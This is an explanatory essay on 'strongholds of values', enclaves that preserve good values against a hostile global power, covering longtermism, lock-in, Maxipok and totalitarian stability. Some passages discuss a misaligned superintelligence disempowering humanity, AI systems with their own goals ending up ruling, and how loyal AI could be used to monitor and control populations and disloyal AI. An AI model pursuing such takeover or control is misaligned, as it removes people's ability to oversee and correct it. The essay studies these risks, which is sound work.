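# Strongholds of benevolent values: keeping part of civilisation out of the hands of a hostile global power

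## What a stronghold of values is and what it guards against

A stronghold of values is a part of civilisation that keeps its own values, and enough resources and protection to act on them, while a stronger power controls almost everything else. Suppose one ruler holds 99% of all the resources that people or their descendants will ever reach, and has no interest in anyone's welfare. A community with better values holds the other 1%. It cannot defeat the ruler or change the ruler's mind, but it can run its own share well, perhaps for a very long time.

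Even one per cent of the accessible star systems would be worth securing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought on how people today might improve the long-term future, puts the total at roughly 10²², so one per cent would be 10²⁰. Nearly everything humans have done so far has happened in a single system.

"Stronghold" is not an established term. People mostly discuss the idea under other names, and usually in passing. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "division of resources", in which groups with very different moral values might split space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, so that only part of the cosmos goes to good use. Other parts of the idea, and most of the vocabulary, come from writing on world government, totalitarianism, lock-in and extreme suffering in the far future.

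### Longtermism and the singleton

Interest in such remote situations comes mainly from longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) separates a weak form, on which long-term effects are at least an important part of what makes an action best, from strong forms, on which they dominate in the most important decisions. In an earlier agenda for the same Oxford institute, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues based the view on two commitments, that all the effects of an action count, not only the direct ones, and that they count equally wherever and whenever they occur. The case also depends on how long the future could be. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could hold a society's values fixed, says life could last millions of years on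 Earth and plausibly trillions in space.

A stronghold of values belongs with what the Global Priorities Institute calls trajectory changes, which are improvements to the future given that humanity survives. Longtermists have mostly concluded that the priority is to prevent extinction. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found that earlier writing tended to favour reducing the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss. They use "human civilisation" for any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by engineered or non-biological successors, and this wide sense is the useful one here.

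Guarding against a hostile global power is not obviously less important than preventing extinction. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives better than even odds that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if all life on Earth ended, it puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around half. If those guesses are roughly right, preventing extinction mainly changes who occupies this part of the cosmos, so its value depends on what the different occupants would want.

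The ruler in the opening example is nearly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow and enforce. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like one coherent agent.

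The term *singleton* is an awkward fit for strongholds, though. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. By the same logic, a ruler is not a singleton if it faces a community that is beyond its control and might someday threaten it. The looser term *global agent* avoids this problem. It means a state, group, person or AI system that can act as one decision-maker over all or nearly all of civilisation. A stronghold could then exist either because the global agent lacks full control or because a true singleton tolerates an enclave. On Bostrom's account, a singleton can contain many agents with their own goals, and a good one might keep a variety of societies as insurance. However, a tolerated enclave keeps its land only as long as the power that allocates land continues to agree.

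Bostrom also describes what a stronghold would guard against, though he doesn't use the word. When a state goes bad, outside influences limit the damage. Rivals can overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, science and technology can filter in from abroad, and its reformers can point to more successful societies. None of this works on a bad singleton, because nothing exists outside it. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." A stronghold would restore a little of that outside influence.

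A stronghold would also bring back some of the problems a good singleton could solve. Bostrom argues that such a singleton could deal with problems that any collection of independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races with very destructive weapons, or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the competitors wanted. A community able to hold out against a bad singleton could also defy a good one. This drawback is more than theoretical if Bostrom is right that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not eventually form a singleton.

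### Lock-in and drift

A bad ruler is a bigger problem if their choices last than if they die or their heirs change course. Lasting outcomes of this kind are called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less after. Extinction is one example, and *global value lock-in* is another. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and none is at all likely to adopt values from outside it.

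Under that definition, a stronghold partly prevents lock-in if it is strong enough to count as a powerful actor, because it keeps the set of surviving values wider. A weaker stronghold survives the lock-in without preventing it. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes how division itself could be locked in. If many independent groups send settlers off in different directions, global coordination could become permanently impossible, and every group would keep its territory whatever it intended to do there.

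Values can also become locked in without a ruler. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book conflates two processes. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and suppress deviation. Or, in a stable universe, decentralised competition might select the fittest values until they are the most common ones. A stronghold is an answer to takeover, but it is much less clear what it could do about competition, because there is no single power to keep out and the community is itself one of the competitors.

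Value drift, the opposite of lock-in, is gradual change in what a person, group or AI system aims at. People seem to store their values as a loose mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, so new experience can shift those values without anyone deciding to change them. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that the same would be true of AI systems. Over centuries, drift might make a cruel ruler less cruel, but it might equally corrupt the values of the community that held out against that ruler.

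### Three kinds of global agent

How much a stronghold is worth depends on what the power outside it wants. Global agents can be indifferent, well-meaning but mistaken, or malevolent.

An indifferent agent may know what is morally valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an immortal dictator who learns this and does not care, and another who avoids learning it so as not to have a change of heart. The paper also describes a misaligned superintelligent AI (one whose goals are not those people wanted it to have) that disempowers humanity but conserves the species, as humans have conserved giant pandas. People survive in that future, but it is still worth close to nothing. They do not have a stronghold, because they are protected but decide nothing important.

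A mistaken agent tries to do good but is wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxies with temples to a favoured god. A malevolent agent wants things to go badly for others. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that a few future actors will try to maximise the bad, though far fewer than will try to do good.

Truly indifferent rulers may be rarer than they seem. A person's preferences can be modelled as U = f(x) + g(y), where f(x) is the satisfaction from spending x on oneself and g(y) is the satisfaction from spending y on moral ends. The function f flattens out, since a tenth palace adds little to nine, while g keeps rising almost linearly. Someone rich enough will therefore spend almost every further unit on moral ends, however weak their moral preference. On this reasoning, a ruler who controlled a galaxy would stay indifferent only if they had essentially no wish to do good.

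*Beyond Existential Risk* sets out the argument and then gives reasons to doubt it. Some selfish desires do not level off as wealth grows, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as people collect stamps. A ruler's moral preferences may also be mistaken, in which case great wealth would only move the ruler from indifference to pursuing the wrong thing.

Rough arithmetic shows why the differences matter. Assume that value is proportional to resources, which is disputed, and that the stronghold produces one unit of good from each unit of resources in its 1%.

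| The global agent | What its 99% yields per unit | Total value, where a perfect future scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | about 0 | 0.01, nearly all from the stronghold |
| Mistaken | say, one fiftieth of the good | about 0.03, two thirds of it from outside |
| Malevolent | as much bad as the stronghold yields good | −0.98 |

If the ruler is malevolent, the stronghold would have to be 99 times as efficient at producing good as the ruler is at producing bad just to bring the total back to zero.

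A stronghold is meant to guard against non-benevolent agents, whether indifferent or malevolent, and it suits the indifferent case best. Under an indifferent ruler, the stronghold supplies almost everything of value, and the ruler bears it no ill will but may still want its resources. Under a malevolent ruler, a stronghold saves the people inside but does not help anyone outside. If the ruler is mistaken, there is an easier remedy, which is to argue with it.

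But the founders of a stronghold might themselves be wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that present society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. Williams calls such wrongdoing an *ongoing moral catastrophe*, whether or not those responsible recognise it. One reason to expect it is that most other societies have been guilty of it. Another is that current practices could be horribly wrong in a great many ways, and even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one is real should be substantial. Animal farming is one candidate. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, and think that many suffer so much that the total value of the present world is plausibly negative. If animal farming is a moral catastrophe, a community that set out to preserve today's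 ordinary values would continue it.

### Refuges, archives and resistance movements

A stronghold differs from a refuge, which keeps people alive through a disaster so that they can rebuild. A refuge can usually plan for an end date. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, natural events mainly threaten civilisation as a whole by throwing up enough dust to block out the sun for a few years. A stronghold faces an opponent that may search, learn and wait, so it has no date by which it can expect the threat to end. The disaster may even look like success if judged by growth alone. Baum and colleagues plot trajectories as curves of civilisation's overall size, and on such a graph a cruel empire that filled the galaxy would appear as a rising curve.

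An archive can record what people valued, but it cannot act on those values. Written records are also incomplete. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies, because they did not write down enough of their views. Future archives might store whole minds that could answer such questions, but an institution with the motive and the means would still have to carry the answers out. An archive becomes a stronghold when it is attached to such an institution.

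A resistance movement tries to retake all of civilisation, whereas a stronghold can succeed without retaking any of it. The difference is less clear to the ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* reports an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously richer and happier. Those countries had this effect without having to send anyone across the border. A peaceful enclave where life is visibly better may unsettle a global agent in the same way, and the enclave's good intentions would do little to protect it.

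### What a stronghold needs

It needs resources, protection, stable values and time.

A stronghold needs enough resources to support a society and pursue its aims, and its community must control them. It is protected if the global agent either cannot take its territory or has a lasting reason not to. *Defence dominance*, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it, would help most. The greatest obstacle would be a *dominant institution*, which has uncontested military and economic superiority and acts to keep it. Such an institution could probably stop anyone else from leaving for empty parts of space.

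Stable values can still change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might do well to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Given Williams's argument, founders who built a stronghold without some provision of that kind would be gambling that they had made no serious mistakes.

For a longtermist, a stronghold is meant to protect value over the whole span that civilisation might last. *AGI and Lock-in* uses "global value lock-in" only for periods of at least millions of years. On that scale, an enclave that falls after three centuries has only postponed the hostile power's control of all civilisation, though those centuries were still worth having for the people who lived in them.

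These needs can conflict. The surest way to stop drift is to stop its causes, and *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that halt philosophy, or technological and social progress altogether. A community that halted progress early enough might keep its values perfectly but lack the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Long before then, it would presumably have fallen behind a rival that kept inventing.

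### The malevolent stronghold

None of the needs in that list is specific to good values. The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values, and an enclave that practises torture could use the same error-checked records, loyal machines and long distances as a benevolent one. A *malevolent stronghold* is a protected part of civilisation that keeps a grave moral wrong going and that outsiders cannot or will not stop. Its rulers need not think of themselves as cruel, and in some of the worst cases they might feel quite justified.

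Such a place would not need 1% of everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia" in which the resources of a single solar system, one in 10²², support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. That system would contain more misery than all of history. Writers on the subject use the term *s-risk* for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. This case reverses the opening example, because a decent power governs almost everything and the small territory holding out against it has gone wrong.

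One view is that people should try to prevent capture altogether, because a global agent able to take 99% of civilisation could probably take the rest. Another is that they should try to secure a share for good values in case capture happens anyway, because even a small part of the future is enormous. A third is that they should try to ensure that no territory is so remote or well defended that an atrocity can continue there forever.

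## The view that global capture must be prevented because no holdout would survive it

If no holdout could survive global capture, planning for a stronghold is a mistake, and people who want good values to survive should work on stopping anyone from becoming that powerful. Much of the support for this view comes from the last part of *AGI and Lock-in*, where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that nobody, with the possible exception of aliens, could overthrow an institution that already dominated the world. A stronghold would only have to hold out against such an institution, not overthrow it, but the measures that would stop a rebellion would also stop a community from arming itself or leaving.

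### How a dominant institution would keep control

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that a dominant institution, with no military or economic rival, already exists and can make any number of AI workers that stay loyal to its goals.

Loyal workers matter because rulers have always depended on people who could turn against them. Some coups succeed because the army or security forces launch them, and others because those forces could stop them but don't. An institution whose AI systems commanded its forces, gathered its intelligence, generated its electricity and made its goods would not have this weakness. Its subjects could harm it only by attacking it, not by going on strike or disobeying orders. Size would not be much of an obstacle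 either. China already governs almost a fifth of the world's population, and *AGI and Lock-in* finds no fundamental barrier to governing all of it.

The institution would then watch everyone who might attack. Because it controls the economy, it could make loyal AI systems that far outnumber both humans and disloyal AI systems, and assign one to each person. That would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person. The watchers would make mistakes, but a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many dangerous steps, any of which might expose the plotters. If each step independently had a one in ten chance of being caught, a plot of fifty steps would escape notice about once in 200 attempts. The institution could also learn from every mistake it noticed.

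Disloyal AI systems would be harder to monitor than people, because a loyal system might not understand what a much more capable one was doing, or why. The institution might therefore have to keep its own AI as capable as any other, possibly by banning more capable systems.

### Military power, escape and ideas

The institution may not need to watch everyone all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, more tentatively, that it would have to control at most three things: access to military capability, escape from its reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas.

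A community would find it difficult to build defences strong enough to hold off a vastly superior power, and the power would probably notice the attempt without much surveillance. Destroying the power would also be difficult, because it could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so an attack would have to cause worldwide destruction. Preventing attacks on that scale might take extensive surveillance, but any civilisation that wanted to avoid being destroyed would need the same surveillance, whether or not it had a tyrant.

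Escape matters because anyone who left could build their own civilisation and expand it until it threatened the institution. The institution could stop guarding against this once it had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the accessible resources in space.

Human dictators censor partly because their human supporters might change their minds, but an institution with truly loyal AI may have little reason to care what its subjects believe. *AGI and Lock-in* allows two exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments. Or the institution might rely on a less capable kind of AI because that AI's goals were more stable, and so need to stop anyone from inventing a more capable kind.

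A stronghold is possible only if the institution fails to control military capability or escape, so that the community can either defend territory within the institution's reach or get beyond it. If the institution failed only to control ideas, people could hold admirable values and teach and publish freely, but it could still take everything they owned. Ideas might help indirectly if they weakened the loyalty of the institution's AI or led to a superior AI outside its control, since either could open a gap in the institution's defences.

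### What it would cost to watch everyone

Constant surveillance could become cheap enough that its price would not be a flaw in the argument. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. Together they perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, is probably similar to or greater than what a human brain does. Paying human-level attention to one person for all 8,760 hours of a year would therefore have cost about $87,600 in computation. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at that rate would bring the annual cost down to between about $290 and $14,600.

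Calculating a world total also requires figures for world population and output. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a projected population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, and Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives a projected output of $123.6 trillion for the year.

| Price of eight A100s, or the same computation | One person for a year | Everyone for a year | Compared with 2026 world output |
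|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour (2022) | $87,600 | $727 trillion | 5.9 times |
| After a 6-fold fall | $14,600 | $121 trillion | 98% |
| After a 300-fold fall | about $290 | $2.4 trillion | 2% |
| $15.52 an hour (November 2026) | about $136,000 | $1,130 trillion | 9.1 times |

Four years into that decade, the price of renting those chips has not clearly fallen. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports a median of $1.94 an hour for one A100 rented on demand, which gives the $15.52 for eight. The rise since 2022 may not be real, because rental terms vary a great deal. Customers who let the provider interrupt their work pay a little over half as much for chips of this generation, which would bring eight A100s down to roughly $8 an hour. The H100, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, did become much cheaper for a while. Its price in the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract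 Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but was still $2.80 in March 2026.

There are also far too few chips to watch everyone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's total AI computing capacity has passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Even if one H100 were enough to watch one person, this capacity would cover only about one person in 550. The shortage might not last, though. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, there would be the equivalent of one H100 per person within six years.

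So nobody could run this system in 2026. That should not reassure a future holdout much, because a real system probably wouldn't have human-level AI watch everyone all the time. Bostrom has described a cheaper option, a "freedom tag" worn by everyone that would transmit encrypted audio and video and pick out signs of forbidden behaviour. A mailing-list post, *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, relays Bostrom's estimate that tags costing $140 each would take less than 1% of world output. If the tags did the routine monitoring and human-level AI examined only 1% of each person's time, the AI would cost about 9% of world output at the November 2026 price. That is very expensive, but a government could conceivably pay it.

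Present-day output is also the wrong comparison for a world with AGI, which *AGI and Lock-in* predicts will be much richer and, by default, contain far more AI systems than humans. If there were a hundred loyal AI workers for every person, assigning one to watch each person around the clock would occupy 1% of them. The share would be higher if many disloyal AI systems also needed watching.

### Why freer rivals weaken a tyranny

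Bryan Caplan reaches a similar conclusion about global capture but thinks surveillance matters much less. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), he argues that better surveillance is unlikely to make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to the system was party members who hid their doubts and rose to the top.

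Caplan's evidence comes from leadership successions in the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev took over after Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control and ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union. In China, Deng Xiaoping followed Mao and let people return to relatively normal lives. Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for totalitarian policies. He rejects the explanation that the systems changed because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

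He thinks the main reason they changed their minds was probably the example of richer, happier countries next door, which senior party members were most likely to see for themselves. A regime could close its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, to keep its future leaders from being tempted. But then it could no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and over the generations it would fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

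A totalitarian world government would not face that choice. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, because officials would, in Caplan's view, find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous. There would also be no outsiders to force change on it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

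A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would be nearly as stable as a single one, since each would be surrounded only by poverty and misery like its own. Caplan writes that secession would be the greater danger for them, because each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad. A small free territory would pose the same kind of threat, which gives the rulers a reason to crush it early.

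Loyal AI would weaken the example set by a free territory. The doubters in Caplan's history were human officials who compared their lives with other people's. If AI systems with fixed goals held those posts, a happier neighbour might not change any minds that mattered. A human ruler could still have a change of heart, or die and leave power to someone milder, although medicine might prevent that death. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition forever. *AGI and Lock-in*, however, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in office only about four years longer, evidently because most lose power before old age can end their rule.

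There is also a rival explanation of why successors were milder. In a discussion on Caplan's newsletter, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, one participant suggests that dictators get rid of anyone as ruthless as they are, so only gentler people remain to succeed them. North Korea might be an exception because a ruling family can choose and groom a brutal heir, although another participant questions whether dynasties select for that. If the purges explain the pattern, a world tyranny run by mortal humans might soften even with no free country left to compare it with. Three or four successions are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

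Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He repeated the figure in a 2008 Econlib blog post. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one.

These numbers do not fit well with the rest of the chapter, where Caplan writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a probability above one half, a 25% risk under a world government would alone put the overall risk above 12.5%. He may have been imagining a loose world government under which countries stayed formally independent, but he does not say so. Still, his estimate is 250 times higher for a single country than for a world with as many countries as now, and only a very large error would reverse that ordering.

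### What the argument takes for granted

Even if a dominant institution could keep its power, it doesn't follow that anyone could become dominant. Bostrom has suggested that one country or bloc might do it through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan replied in 2008 that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. How long it would need to do so depends on the pace of events. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that AI might speed up technological and social change so much that a single year would bring a great deal of turmoil. A lead of a few months could then matter as much as a lead of decades did before.

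Finnveden and his co-authors also mostly make claims about what is feasible, not what is likely. Some people would probably choose to build an institution that they could not later change, though perhaps very few. A number of past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. A ruler would not have to secure it all at once, and might first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then extend that to a few centuries, and so on. This weakens the case against strongholds a little, because the ruler's control would be incomplete early in that process, and a holdout might still form after the ruler had captured most of civilisation.

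The argument also assumes that the AI workers would be loyal, which *AGI and Lock-in* treats as less certain than the institution's ability to fend off enemies. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If people kept building more, and more capable, systems without solving that problem, AI systems with goals of their own would probably end up ruling. That would also be a form of global capture, and there is no obvious reason why a holdout would do better against it.

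Cybersecurity is the main admitted source of doubt about the three controls. A world with very centralised power might be vulnerable to hacks that would do much less damage in a decentralised one. If so, a small group could threaten the whole system without an army or a fleet. It might use that threat to protect its territory, although the ruler would have a strong reason to find the hackers before they could bargain. How likely this is depends on computer systems that nobody has designed yet.

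The argument is weakest if some communities have already left and formed independent settlements that the institution cannot reach or inspect, because its superiority is then no longer uncontested. *AGI and Lock-in* makes an exception for aliens because they might be as powerful as the institution when it first met them. Human settlers with a long enough head start could be in the same position. Under defence dominance they would keep what they had, and otherwise the outcome is hard to predict. But a colony on Mars would probably still be within the institution's reach, and a slow ship to another star might be overtaken by the institution's faster ships.

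### Acting before power is consolidated

People who want to prevent global capture have to act before one power becomes dominant. People who want a stronghold probably have to secure its defences or its escape before then too, because afterwards the dominant power controls who can arm and who can leave.

If both kinds of effort have to come early, prevention looks better at first sight because much more is at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an indifferent agent captures civilisation, and that a stronghold would hold 1% of the resources. Raising the stronghold's chance of survival from zero to 100% adds 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1% of the value of an ideal future. Reducing the chance of capture from 10% to 9.9% adds the same amount if a future without capture would be close to ideal. That assumption is generous, and if such a future would be only a tenth as good as the ideal, the chance of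 capture would have to fall to 9% to match the stronghold. The comparison also leaves out how hard each task is, which nobody has estimated well.

As prevention, Caplan proposes that countries open their markets to each other without merging politically, because competition for people and capital gives governments a reason to treat citizens well. He also suggests that historians make the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao as widely known as Hitler's, and explain how political centralisation contributed to them. He recommends leaving individuals free to use technologies such as genetic engineering but heavily scrutinising their use by governments, because parents would want many different traits in their children, while a government might breed for obedience. *AGI and Lock-in* makes no such proposals, but its argument implies some warning signs: one group with a monopoly on loyal AI workers,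 a military lead that nobody can contest, or a veto over who may settle space.

People also have good reasons to build some of the tools that a hostile global power would use. Preventing anyone from making weapons that could destroy civilisation might require worldwide surveillance, and *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever being locked in. If a well-meaning coalition built such a system, whoever took over the coalition would control it. Caplan thinks exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government that later turns totalitarian. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, but he thinks the history of totalitarian regimes shows that people underrate moderation and doing nothing.

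## The view that saving a small share of the future is worth the effort

Working only to prevent capture makes most sense if a captured future is worthless whatever anyone does inside it. Many longtermists have reasoned roughly this way, following a rule Bostrom calls Maxipok. People who think a small share of the future is worth saving have to show that the rule is wrong by enough to matter when the share is only 1%.

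### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Under Maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that every year of delay in settling the universe prevents an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still care more about whether settlement eventually happens than about how soon, because a delay of a few years is tiny compared with the billions of years that failure would lose. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who are neutral about risk. He also recommends Maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern.

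A stable global tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok supports efforts to prevent one. But under Maxipok, improving life in a small part of the universe counts for nothing if the catastrophe still happens.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against Maxipok and traces the rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth close to nothing and one worth some very large amount. Futures in between have little probability, and no action can move the outcome outside the two clusters. Maxipok follows if people can also change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they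 are.

The objection predates the name. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that Bostrom had shown the importance of humanity's long-term potential, but denied that this singled out existential risk, because a much broader class of actions might affect that potential.

The most important objection for strongholds concerns the division of resources. If groups with different values each take part of the cosmos, the future could achieve anything from 0 to 100% of its possible value, depending on how much the better groups hold. This is true even if only one use of resources is worth much, since some groups might choose it while others don't, and even if most societies improve over time, as long as a few powerful ones don't. People could also shift the shares slightly. If better moral views had a little more support when space settlement began,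 the future would be a little better, even if no one had averted a catastrophe.

A stronghold is a very lopsided division, in which one group has almost everything.

### The term missing from the formula

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for how much an action improves the future. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody takes the action, and K₀ the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if somebody does take it. The improvement is then

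(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen. Their sum is P₁K₁ − P₀K₀.

A future with a catastrophe appears nowhere in this sum, which is correct only if every such future is worth zero. To include strongholds, let L₀ and L₁ be the expected value of the future *after* a catastrophe, without the action and with it. The formula then needs another part:

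(1 − P₁)L₁ − (1 − P₀)L₀.

If the ruler is indifferent and there would otherwise be no stronghold, L₀ is zero, leaving (1 − P₁)L₁, which includes everything a stronghold achieves under such a ruler. An analyst who used the original formula would find that a programme to create strongholds had no existential or trajectory impact, and would probably cancel it.

Saying that a captured world with a surviving stronghold has not suffered an existential catastrophe would avoid the extra term, but it would also count a 99% loss as an OK outcome. Maxipok would then greatly overvalue strongholds, as the numbers below show. The definition does leave some room for this reading. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers on the subject are not completely clear or uniform about what counts as such a catastrophe.

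### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an indifferent agent captures civilisation, and no other risk of catastrophe. A future without capture is worth 1, and a captured future without a stronghold is worth 0. If capture happened, a stronghold programme would have a 50% chance of reserving 1% of all resources for good values.

The result depends on v(s), the value of a future in which good values control a share s of the resources. The simplest assumption is that value is proportional to resources, so v(s) = s. Another is that value levels off quickly, as in v(s) = 1.01s/(s + 0.01).

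| Share kept | Value if proportional | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If value is proportional to the share saved, the programme gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.001 of a full future, the same as cutting the chance of capture from 20% to 19.9%. If value levels off, the programme gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.505, or about 0.05, the same as cutting the chance of capture from 20% to about 15%.

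Now suppose value is proportional but someone counts a world with a stronghold as having avoided catastrophe. The programme then raises the chance of an OK outcome from 80% to 90%, so its existential impact is 0.1, a hundred times the true gain. The average value of an OK outcome also falls from 1 to 0.89, which makes the trajectory impact −0.099. The formula still gives the right total because it adds the two impacts, but a follower of Maxipok considers only the existential impact.

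Even the smaller gain might deserve attention. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that longtermists should work on "grand challenges" as well as existential risk. Its test is whether the decisions surrounding an event could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In this example, the future has an expected value of 0.8 before the programme, so a gain of 0.001 is an improvement of 0.125%, which passes. The programme would fail the test if its chance of success were below 40%.

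A future without capture would probably fall short of the perfect one that the example assumes. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) expects a future that avoids catastrophe to achieve only 5–10% of what the best feasible future would. That makes prevention less valuable, but it favours the stronghold only if the stronghold would use its resources better than everyone else would, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. If the stronghold also achieves 10% of what its resources allow, the programme is again worth only a tenth of a point.

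Another reason to value prevention a little less is that the futures it saves may be worse than the average free future. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than most to be uncoordinated, badly run or vulnerable. The same is presumably true of a world that only just escapes capture.

### Where value levels off

The curve in the example is convenient for arithmetic, but it is an odd description of anyone's values. On this curve, value grows strongly until good people have settled about 10²⁰ star systems, and grows little after that. It is hard to think of a moral view that would put the bend there.

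Common-sense morality would put it much earlier. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. MacAskill and Assadi admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Such a utopia would fit in one solar system. If it already has most of the value any future could have, a stronghold with a few safe star systems would be nearly as good as a free universe. The programme would then gain close to 0.1, as much as halving the chance of capture would.

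On a proportional view, a small society is worth almost nothing by comparison. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The realistic answers for the programme are therefore probably close to either 0.001 or 0.1, with few plausible views in between.

The larger estimate of a stronghold's value requires an upper limit on the value of the *difference* humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If the limit instead applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then human descendants can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost a straight line, so a stronghold with 1% of humanity's resources would again be worth about 1% of what humanity could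 achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse find a limit on the difference humanity makes hard to defend, because it can favour one option over another even when the rejected option gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value.

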